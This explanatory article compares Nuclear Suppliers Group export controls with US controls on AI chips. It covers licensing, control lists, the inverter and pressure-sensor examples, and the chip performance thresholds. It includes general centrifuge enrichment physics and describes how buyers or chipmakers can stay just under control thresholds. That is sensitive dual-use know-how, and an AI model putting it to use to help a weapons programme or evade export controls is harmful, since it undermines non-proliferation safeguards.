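# Export controls on dual-use technology: the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the control of AI chips

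## What export controls are, and why nuclear goods and AI chips are compared

An export control is a national rule that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments apply such rules mainly to dual-use items, which have civil uses as well as military or weapons uses. Since the 1970s the countries that sell nuclear equipment have coordinated their controls, chiefly through the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal body of exporting states. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, and of the machines used to make them. Some allies have adopted part of those restrictions, and some authors now propose a suppliers' group for chips, modelled on the nuclear one.

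### One shipment

A pressure transducer is a sensor that turns the pressure of a gas into an electrical signal. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, sells them for uses such as making bright LEDs and medical sterilizers, as TheBlaze (2012) reported from the company's website. Gas centrifuges that enrich uranium also use them, so the sensors are dual-use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces controls on dual-use exports, defines dual-use items in *Part 772* of the American export rules as those with "both commercial and military or proliferation applications".

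An American exporter needs a licence to ship these sensors to China and may not ship them to Iran at all. A licence is the government's permission for one export or a class of exports, often with conditions. From 2009 to 2011 Sihai Cheng, a Chinese citizen, supplied Iran with 1,185 MKS sensors, according to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's announcement of his sentence, *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*. He knew they were going to Kalaye Electric, the company responsible for Iran's centrifuge programme. He pleaded guilty in December 2015 and received nine years in prison, then the longest American sentence for export violations.

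Kalaye Electric was the end user, the party abroad that receives and ultimately uses the item. The American definition excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries, so Cheng, who only passed the goods on, was not an end user. The end use was uranium enrichment. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) words the end-use test for exporters as a question: "What will they do with it?"

A re-export is the shipment of a controlled item from the country that imported it to a third country. If a sensor goes from the United States to China and then to Iran, the second leg is a re-export. American controls apply to that leg too, so a trader in China may need permission from Washington to send an American sensor onward. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a reexport?*, a foreign-made article also generally comes under the American rules if controlled American content makes up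 more than 25 percent of its value. The threshold is 10 percent for countries that Washington designates as supporters of terrorism.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what. Most everyday goods are not on any control list and don't need a licence for most destinations, but they usually need one if the buyer is on a government list of restricted parties.

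Even with a licence, lawfully sold goods can be diverted, meaning moved to a buyer or use that the licence does not allow. In another case over MKS sensors, the Department of Justice alleged that conspirators in a scheme that began in 2007 exported sensors to China under licences belonging to legitimate business customers, then had the parts delivered to other end users.

### Sanctions, treaties, tariffs and persuasion

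Governments have other tools for keeping technology from a rival or for restricting trade, and it helps to keep them apart.

Export controls usually restrict particular items, whereas sanctions bar dealings with a named country, company or person, often including payments, and the nature of the goods may hardly matter. In the United States, different departments run the two systems, as *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains. BIS handles dual-use goods, the State Department handles weapons, and an office of the Treasury handles export restrictions that rest on financial sanctions. The two systems overlap, because BIS also keeps a list of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship without a licence. The European Union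 has no such list and has to use its sanctions powers for the same purpose.

An arms control treaty binds the states that join it, including would-be buyers. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty also obliges its members to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. The NSG, by contrast, is an informal group whose members agree on guidelines voluntarily (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). Developing countries regularly complain that the suppliers' controls infringe the right of access that the treaty gave them. China, a member of the NSG, has raised a version of this complaint at the UN General Assembly, which adopted China's resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024. The chip controls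 are not based on a comparable treaty, so countries that cannot buy chips have not agreed to go without them.

Export controls differ from tariffs. A tariff is a tax, usually on imports, and anyone willing to pay it can buy the goods. If a government refuses an export licence, however, the exporter may not sell the goods to the foreign buyer at any price.

Demand-side policy tries to change what a state wants. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe two attempts. Diplomats offered Iran reactor technology and an assured supply of fuel if it would abandon its enrichment programme, but the effort collapsed. Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Qaddafi to dismantle Libya's programme. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that even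 developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. If so, Kemp concluded, policy has to work on motives again. This argument challenges the whole idea of controlling supply, which nuclear suppliers have practised for decades.

### Why a bomb programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. Few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction, and the two that matter most are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), from the Union of Concerned Scientists, says the main constraint on building nuclear weapons is the shortage of weapon-usable fissile material. The amounts needed are small. The IAEA plans its inspections using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone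 could make a bomb. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives this as 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A country makes it by putting uranium in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and then separating the plutonium from the spent fuel. Well-established chemical methods can do this because plutonium and uranium are different elements. But spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

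The other route starts from natural uranium, of which only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is about one percent heavier and behaves almost identically in chemical reactions. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade material is typically 90 percent or above.

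The standard tool for enriching uranium today is the gas centrifuge, a hollow cylinder that spins at very high speed. Operators fill it with uranium hexafluoride gas. The heavier molecules move to the wall while the lighter ones collect near the centre, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. A circulating flow then carries the lighter gas towards one end, where it leaves slightly enriched.

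A single pass through a centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Wood and colleagues give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched stream is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the depleted stream. Getting from natural uranium to weapons grade requires raising that ratio more than a thousandfold, from about 1:140 to 9:1. Plants therefore connect centrifuges in cascades, with machines in series to raise the enrichment and machines in parallel to raise the output. Wood and colleagues write that 30 to 40 stages in series are enough to reach weapons grade, even with first-generation centrifuges.

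Building the machines is the hard part. A centrifuge's theoretical maximum performance rises with the fourth power of the speed at its rim, and its actual performance with closer to the square. The rotor's material limits the rim speed to roughly √(σ/ρ), where σ is the material's tensile strength and ρ its density, so the material must be both very strong and very light. The bearings have to survive such speeds, and the lack of reliable ones defeated American efforts during the Second World War. Long rotors vibrate at their natural bending frequencies as they speed up, so builders often join short segments with flexible bellows that damp the vibration. The gas also has to stay at low pressure, because if it condenses on the wall, the rotor loses its balance and crashes. This is one reason centrifuge builders want good pressure sensors.

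A country that cannot make all this itself will find it hard to buy, since the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines call for restraint in selling sensitive equipment. But centrifuges also have a civil use, as the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. A plant just large enough to supply one commercial reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

### What AI chips do, and who makes them

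An AI model consists largely of numbers, often many billions, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Nearly all of this computation is multiplication and addition. An AI chip is a processor that can perform far more of these operations at once than an ordinary computer processor.

A rough calculation shows why developers need so many chips. The H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run whose size is publicly known, which produced the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At its full rated speed, one H100 would need about 250 billion seconds, or 8,000 years, to perform that many. A hundred thousand H100s would need about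 a month, and somewhat more in practice, since chips rarely reach their rated speed.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), leading AI projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At the H100's release price of $34,000, a hundred thousand chips cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Projects still need chips after training ends, because every answer to a user takes computation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving users.

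The supply of these chips runs through a handful of firms.

| Step | Main firms | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| Design, with separate manufacture | Huawei | China |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

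Nvidia's chips made up about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and more than 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. Like most chip designers, Nvidia owns no factory to make them, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, according to *Research and Development*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI).

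TSMC also joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and supplies it fast enough to keep the processor working. By the end of 2025, memory had become the most expensive part of the chip, accounting for about two-thirds of component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Three companies share the market for this memory. SK Hynix held 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

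These manufacturers depend on specialised equipment. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength to print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML makes these machines. Japan is another important source of chipmaking equipment. Huawei is partly outside this supply chain because it turned to separate manufacturing after American controls restricted its access to TSMC. Its chips made up roughly 6 percent of the total in 2025.

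### Where the comparison leads

AI chips are compared to fissile material because both are physical, hard to produce, and made with inputs that come from few suppliers. A government that cannot control what happens inside a foreign laboratory or data centre can still block exports of what goes into it.

No single country owns the whole chip supply chain, and the United States began its controls alone. According to CSIS, they cover items outside the lists that the NSG and similar groups agree on unanimously, and the Netherlands and Japan joined later, through a reported deal with Washington. It is unclear whether other suppliers will refuse the sales that Washington refuses, and keep refusing when a buyer offers good money or threatens to retaliate.

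Controlled goods may also reach barred buyers. Cheng illegally moved more than a thousand sensors to Iran. AI chips are small and expensive, and a barred buyer might obtain them from one of their many lawful buyers. How many chips get through this way, and is that enough to matter to a buyer who needs tens of thousands?

Finally, a buyer that can neither buy the goods legally nor smuggle them may make them itself. Pakistan built its centrifuges from designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had copied while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and Huawei now produces AI chips without TSMC. How good do such substitutes become, how quickly do they improve, and does the refusal to sell speed up their development?

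## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that have agreed on the conditions foreign buyers must meet to import their nuclear goods. They include the United States, Russia, China and every member of the European Union, as well as smaller suppliers such as Argentina, Kazakhstan and South Africa. Because the group is not a treaty body, its officials call the governments "participating governments" rather than members. Each government commits to applying the group's rules, the NSG Guidelines, through national law.

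The member governments decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule or a new member. Each government decides on its own exporters' licence applications, and the group can neither approve nor forbid a sale. Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that nobody in the NSG verifies that a government applies the guidelines correctly, whereas IAEA inspectors verify that states keep their agreements with the agency.

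All 48 governments meet once a year in a plenary, which takes the formal decisions. Between plenaries, diplomats posted to Vienna and officials from the capitals negotiate changes to the guidelines in the Consultative Group. A Technical Experts Group advises them on which items to add to the control lists and which to drop because they have become too common to control. Governments tell one another about suspicious purchases at an annual Information Exchange Meeting, and licensing and customs officials meet separately to compare practice. The group has no secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers, the United States runs the system for sharing information and Germany hosts the website, according to the group's description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

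### The treaty clause behind the lists

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains one sentence on exports, Article III.2. Parties may not supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state (any country except the five the treaty recognises as nuclear powers) unless the material comes under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium or enriched uranium.

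The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared". A centrifuge rotor clearly qualifies, but a pump or a valve might not. In 1971 a group of fifteen states began meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a common reading. They wanted to meet the treaty obligation "on a basis of fair commercial competition", so that a supplier with a strict reading would not lose orders to one with a looser one. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers the requirement for safeguards. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members, all parties to the treaty, according to its working paper of March 2026, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

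The NSG began separately in 1975, after India had tested a nuclear device made with imported civil technology. Its seven founders included France, which was outside the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the treaty. The NSG took over most of the trigger list, and it also controls dual-use equipment and technology, such as the design information for a reactor. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) told the treaty's review conference on behalf of the NSG chair that Article III.2 does not cover either of these.

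The NSG also requires more inspection. Suppose a country outside the treaty has two reactors, an imported one that the IAEA inspects and a home-built one that it does not. Under Article III.2 and the Zangger rules, a supplier may sell equipment for the inspected reactor, because safeguards cover what that equipment produces. Since 1992 the NSG has required full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all nuclear material in the country, so the supplier must refuse until the second reactor is under inspection too.

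### Conditions for items on the trigger list

The guidelines have two parts, each with its own control list. Part 1, first published in 1978, covers items made specially for nuclear use: nuclear material, reactors and their equipment, heavy water and similar materials for reactors, and plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make fuel. It also covers related technology and software. Many entries are examples, and a licensing official may have to judge whether a component meets the "especially designed or prepared" test.

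Before a supplier authorises the export of such an item, the buyer's government, not just the company that placed the order, has to give a formal assurance that nobody will use it for a nuclear explosive. If the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state, it also needs a full-scope safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2007) allowed an exception where a supply was essential to the safe operation of an existing reactor. Contracts that predate this 1992 rule are also exempt, and the group made an exception for India in 2008. Under a provision added in 2005, supplier and buyer are to arrange substitute safeguards if the IAEA can no longer do its work in a country.

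The buyer must protect the material and facilities against theft and sabotage, to a standard that the two governments agree on and that follows IAEA recommendations. Anyone who receives the goods from the buyer must give the same assurances the buyer gave. For the most sensitive goods, including heavy water, weapon-usable material and enrichment and reprocessing equipment, the buyer also needs the original supplier's consent before re-exporting them.

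These conditions apply to sales between participating governments as well as sales to outsiders. This partly answers the complaint that the group is a closed club, since most participants import nuclear goods and must also give the assurances.

A buyer could meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's formal conditions and still be developing nuclear weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a safeguards agreement. After inspectors uncovered the programme, the group adopted the Non-Proliferation Principle in 1994. Under this principle, even when a buyer meets the formal conditions, a supplier should authorise a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods won't contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. This leaves much to each supplier's judgement, so two suppliers may reach different decisions from the same information.

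### Enrichment and reprocessing

Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium can produce bomb material directly, so the guidelines have always set them apart. For years the main rule was that suppliers should exercise restraint, without a list of tests that a buyer had to pass. In July 2011 the IAEA (2011) published a revised Part 1 with minimum criteria. A supplier should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the recipient state:

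- belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and complies fully with it;
- is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA finding that it has breached its safeguards agreement;
- adheres to the NSG Guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it runs effective export controls;
- has an agreement with the supplier's government on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer;
- has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection; and
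- has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and the main conventions on nuclear safety.

The recipient also needs an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places than the ordinary safeguards agreement does. States with a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's board have an alternative. Maletta and colleagues read this as a reference to Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other jointly with the IAEA. Brazil has argued that an additional protocol would be an unnecessary burden while the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

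Even when a buyer passes these tests, suppliers of established enrichment technology should avoid sharing design and manufacturing knowledge as far as practicable, and should deliver equipment on terms that keep the buyer from copying it. Tropepi reported that in 2024 the participating governments completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice and left this arrangement unchanged.

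### The dual-use list

Iraq also exposed a gap in the group's controls. Iraqi buyers had imported industrial goods that no NSG list covered and used them to build equipment that the group did control. In 1992 the group responded with Part 2 of the guidelines and a second control list, for dual-use goods that could make a major contribution to a weapons programme or to uninspected nuclear work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page divides these goods into six categories: industrial equipment, materials, enrichment components, heavy-water equipment, instruments for testing nuclear explosives, and components for the explosives themselves. The list includes pressure sensors of the kind that Sihai Cheng sent to Iran.

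Most buyers of dual-use goods have nothing to do with nuclear energy, and controlling every pump or laser would overwhelm licensing offices. Entries on the dual-use list are therefore narrow and often set numerical thresholds. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, governments considering a new entry first ask "have proliferators actually sought these items?" and then whether control is feasible and useful. They look at how many firms make the item, how much of it ordinary industry uses and what quantity a weapons programme would need. A threshold must be low enough to stop a weapons programme from buying what it needs just below it, but not so low that it catches thousands of harmless sales.

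The governments revise both lists every year, often in small ways. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reported that its 2025 plenary changed the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by expanding it through a turbine, by adjusting the temperature range and adding helium. The group posts such changes on its website after each plenary but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years, and each government chooses which of the two dates to follow. Changes agreed in July 2023 did not appear in the official text until April 2026, so for almost three years an exporter in one country could need a licence for an item that a competitor in another could ship without one.

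For goods on this list, suppliers assess risk case by case and don't have to insist on full-scope safeguards or the other fixed conditions of Part 1. *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* sets out the basic principle that suppliers should not authorise a transfer for use in a nuclear explosive or an uninspected fuel plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. They should also refuse a transfer if the risk of diversion to such a use is unacceptable.

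### An order for inverters

One example is the frequency changer, also called an inverter. Mains electricity alternates at 50 or 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The speed of a common type of electric motor depends on this frequency, so factories control the motor's speed by putting an inverter between it and the mains. Inverters drive elevators, fans, conveyor belts and machine tools. They also drive centrifuges, and Pakistan bought inverters abroad for its enrichment programme.

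A centrifuge motor needs current at an unusually high frequency. Early aluminium centrifuges had rotors roughly 10 centimetres across, with rims that moved at roughly 350 metres per second. A rotor that size has a circumference of about 0.31 metres, so it turns 350 ÷ 0.31, or about 1,100, times a second. With the simplest kind of motor, which turns once per cycle of the current, the inverter has to supply about 1,100 Hz. It must also hold that frequency steady to keep the rotor away from the speeds at which it vibrates.

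The dual-use list covers inverters that can drive a motor and have all three characteristics below. The American and EU control lists include the same entry as 3A225.

| Characteristic in the list | Typical elevator drive | Drive for the centrifuge above |
|---|---|---|
| Multiphase output of 40 volt-amperes or more | Yes, usually several thousand | Yes |
| Operation at 600 Hz or more | No, usually 60 Hz or less | Yes, about 1,100 Hz |
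| Frequency control better than 0.2 percent | Often | Yes |

The elevator drive is far more powerful than the list requires and may be just as accurate, but it doesn't meet the frequency test, so its maker can usually export it without a licence. The centrifuge drive meets all three tests. If its maker had designed it especially for centrifuges, it would instead be subject to the trigger list and the stricter conditions of Part 1.

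If a trading company orders 300 inverters rated at 1,200 Hz from a manufacturer in a participating country and states on the form that they are for elevators, the manufacturer must first classify the product. Sometimes it only has to read the model number. According to Beckhoff's *Dual Use*, a documentation page for industrial drives, export controls apply to drives that reach 600 Hz but not to those limited to 599 Hz, and the type code shows which kind a drive is. Because software could convert one kind into the other, software that raises an inverter's performance to the controlled level is also controlled (BIS, 2023).

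The inverters in this order are on the list, so the manufacturer applies to its government for a licence. The licensing officer obtains a statement of what the goods are for and where they will be, and an assurance that they will not go into a nuclear explosive or an uninspected nuclear plant. The officer then weighs the risk. According to Reitmann, the criteria include whether the item suits the declared use, whether the recipient has taken part in clandestine procurement, and whether the recipient's country has export controls good enough to prevent diversion. The officer also considers that country's record on non-proliferation, including any nuclear facilities it keeps from inspectors.

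This order fails on its declared use because no elevator needs 1,200 Hz. A trading company is also an odd end user for elevator parts, unless it can name the building firm that will install them. High-speed machine-tool spindles do need such frequencies, so the case would be harder if the company had named a machine shop. The officer would then have to find out whether the shop existed, how many spindles it had and why it wanted 300 drives, and could still wrongly approve or refuse the order.

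When a government refuses an export licence, the buyer may then try a manufacturer in another country. To prevent this, the refusing government sends the other participants a denial notice identifying the item and the intended recipient. Under the no-undercut rule, a government that receives an application for the same sale should not approve it without first consulting the government that refused. The second government learns the reasons for the refusal through this consultation, but it may still approve the sale because each government makes its own licensing decisions.

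The buyer could also order inverters that fall below the threshold. A rotor 20 centimetres across reaches the same rim speed at half the frequency, about 560 Hz, so inverters rated at 590 Hz would be enough. These are not on the list, and neither are many other parts that a centrifuge plant uses. To cover unlisted items, the governments agreed on a catch-all control at a plenary in Göteborg in 2004. Under it, national law should require a licence for an unlisted item that is or may be intended, even in part, for a nuclear explosive activity. In practice this works when the exporter knows of the purpose or when its government, often acting on intelligence, warns it. Otherwise the exporter can ship the 590 Hz inverters without a licence.

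Another weakness of the catch-all is that the group only encourages governments to share refusals made under it, whereas sharing denial notices is an established procedure for items on the dual-use list. If a buyer is refused unlisted goods, the next supplier it approaches may therefore not know about the refusal.

Even for listed goods, the system depends on governments sharing what they know. Reitmann writes that they now share less as relations between several participating governments have worsened, and sees little prospect that they will pass sensitive information to countries they regard as rivals. The IAEA would like to see the denial notices too, since a cluster of refused orders can point to a secret programme. The governments have not reached consensus on this because some worry about the commercial secrets in the notices.

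### States that follow the rules from outside

A government that has not joined the group can still declare, in a letter to the head of the IAEA, that it will follow the guidelines. Maletta and colleagues list six states that have done so: India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The declaration gives a state no rights in the group, and the group does not check whether the state complies. Participating governments exchange denial notices among themselves, so a state that has made the declaration may not know about a refusal it would be willing to respect.

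Many more states have copied the control lists without a formal declaration. In 2015 the NSG's chair reported that 79 members of the United Nations had adopted nuclear control lists. One reason is Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. Copying the NSG's lists, often through the EU regulation that combines them with the lists of similar groups, saves a small government from writing its own. Adoption matters most where goods change ships. Some of the world's largest shipping hubs are in countries outside the NSG, and Reitmann describes several of those countries as models of how to apply the controls. The count of 79 is good evidence of how widely the lists have been adopted but weaker evidence of their effect, because a country can pass the law without having port officers who can recognise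 a listed inverter in a container.

### How often governments refuse

The NSG neither collects nor publishes figures on the licences that its participants grant or refuse. In a description of its work that the IAEA circulated in 2026, the group says only in general terms that "few NPT parties have been refused items" on its lists, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Outsiders can't test this claim without figures, and the group has an interest in making it because it counters the charge that suppliers deny developing countries peaceful technology.

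The best public numbers come from the European Union. Maletta and colleagues report that its member states refused 813 licences for dual-use exports in 2022, worth 0.04 percent of all EU exports to the rest of the world. Reitmann reports that export controls covered about 2 percent of EU exports that year. Governments therefore refused roughly one fiftieth, by value, of the trade that needed permission.

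These figures cover all dual-use items, including goods on the missile, chemical weapons and conventional arms lists. The EU doesn't break the refusals down by list, so nobody can tell from the figures how many of the 813 concerned nuclear goods. The value of an export is also a poor guide to its importance. A few hundred inverters or pressure sensors cost little compared with a year of European exports, but they may be the parts a centrifuge plant is missing.

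A count of refusals also leaves out sales that never reached a licensing office, because the exporter dropped a suspicious enquiry or the buyer expected a refusal and didn't ask. Refusals will be rare if the controls deter well, but also if officers approve too much or if weapons programmes buy through front companies whose applications look innocent. The 813 refusals are consistent with all three explanations, and they don't show whether the refused buyers later found the goods elsewhere.

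The low count doesn't settle the developing countries' complaint either, since a state that expects a refusal may give up its plans without applying. However, Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why countries succeed or fail in building civil nuclear power. These studies attribute the outcomes mainly to domestic politics, economics and shocks such as reactor accidents, and give little attention to export controls. That makes it less likely that the NSG has held back many civil programmes, though a refusal may still have stopped a particular country's project.

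## Deciding which chips are restricted

The American rules define restricted AI chips by their performance because no chip is "especially designed or prepared" for the uses that worry governments. An H100 does the same multiplications and additions whether it is training a chatbot or a system for finding military targets, so its design doesn't show which use the buyer intends. A centrifuge rotor, by contrast, has hardly any use except enriching uranium, so a control list can identify it by its purpose.

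The Bureau of Industry and Security began the chip controls with its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The agency wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its population. It added that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it harder to tell which goods would serve a restricted use.

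The NSG's dual-use list also sets numerical limits, and its 600 Hz limit for inverters separates nuclear from other uses fairly well. A performance limit for AI chips separates civil from military uses less well, because civil and military developers both want the fastest chips they can get, and both also buy chips below the limit.

### The 2022 test: processing power and connection speed

BIS added entry 3A090 to the American control list. The entry covered only chips that reached two limits. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it was handling. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable, since shorter numbers are easier to process.

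The second limit was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) between a chip and other chips, counting both directions but not the chip's link to its own memory. Connection speed matters because the chips in a training run have to keep sharing partial results, and slow connections leave them waiting much of the time.

Both limits closely match the A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100. According to Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. The chip's connections transfer data at exactly 600 GB/s.

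The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a seller could avoid it by staying under either one. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with connections at 400 GB/s instead of 900. Both chips kept their full speed at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Developers could partly make up for the slower connections by dividing the work so that chips exchanged less data.

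### The 2023 test: total processing performance and density

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency said it had learned that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the connection limit, so a fast processor now came under the entry however slowly it communicated. It also defined the arithmetic more exactly, because companies had complained that there were several ways to count operations. The new measure is total processing performance (TPP):

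TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula doubles MacTOPS, which usually gives the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If different bit lengths give different scores, the highest one counts. Manufacturers often advertise a higher speed for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many zeros, but the exporter has to use the ordinary "dense" speed.

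The H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second drops to 989 trillion at 16 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, from a firm that studies the chip industry. The H20, a later Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, reaches 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to CompareAll's *NVIDIA GeForce H20 (96GB)*, a page on a product-comparison site. The three scores are:

- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
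- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

If BIS had limited only TPP, buyers could easily have avoided the limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips and combining them. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Suppose Nvidia cut the H100 design into nine equal pieces and sold each as a separate chip. Each piece would have a TPP of about 1,760, far below 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip, about 19.4. Only processing silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

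The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the 2023 thresholds when it reissued the entry in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the thresholds apply as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a, the more restricted group |
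| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b, the less restricted group |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Anything else | | Outside both groups |

### What each redesign gave up

The A800 and H800 both exceeded a TPP of 4,800, so the 2023 rule covered them. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 (814 square millimetres), with most of the processing capacity disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400.

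| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

Nvidia reduced the connection speed of the A800 and H800 but not their processing power. The H20 has about 85 percent less processing power than the H100, but Nvidia could restore the fast connections because BIS no longer limited them. Nvidia also gave it faster memory than the H100's, since BIS did not limit memory speed either.

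The density limit did make this redesign expensive, because Nvidia had to use a full-sized piece of advanced silicon to deliver 15 percent of the H100's processing power when a much smaller piece could have done the same.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read and write data in its memory. Whether it matters more than processing power depends on the task.

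A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, from memory. Akash Network calculates the number of operations per byte read for one layer of a model, treating its weights as a table with d rows and d columns. Processing B tokens together takes 2Bd² operations and requires reading d²p bytes, where p is the number of bytes per weight. The chip therefore performs 2B/p operations per byte. With 16-bit weights, p is 2, so the ratio equals B.

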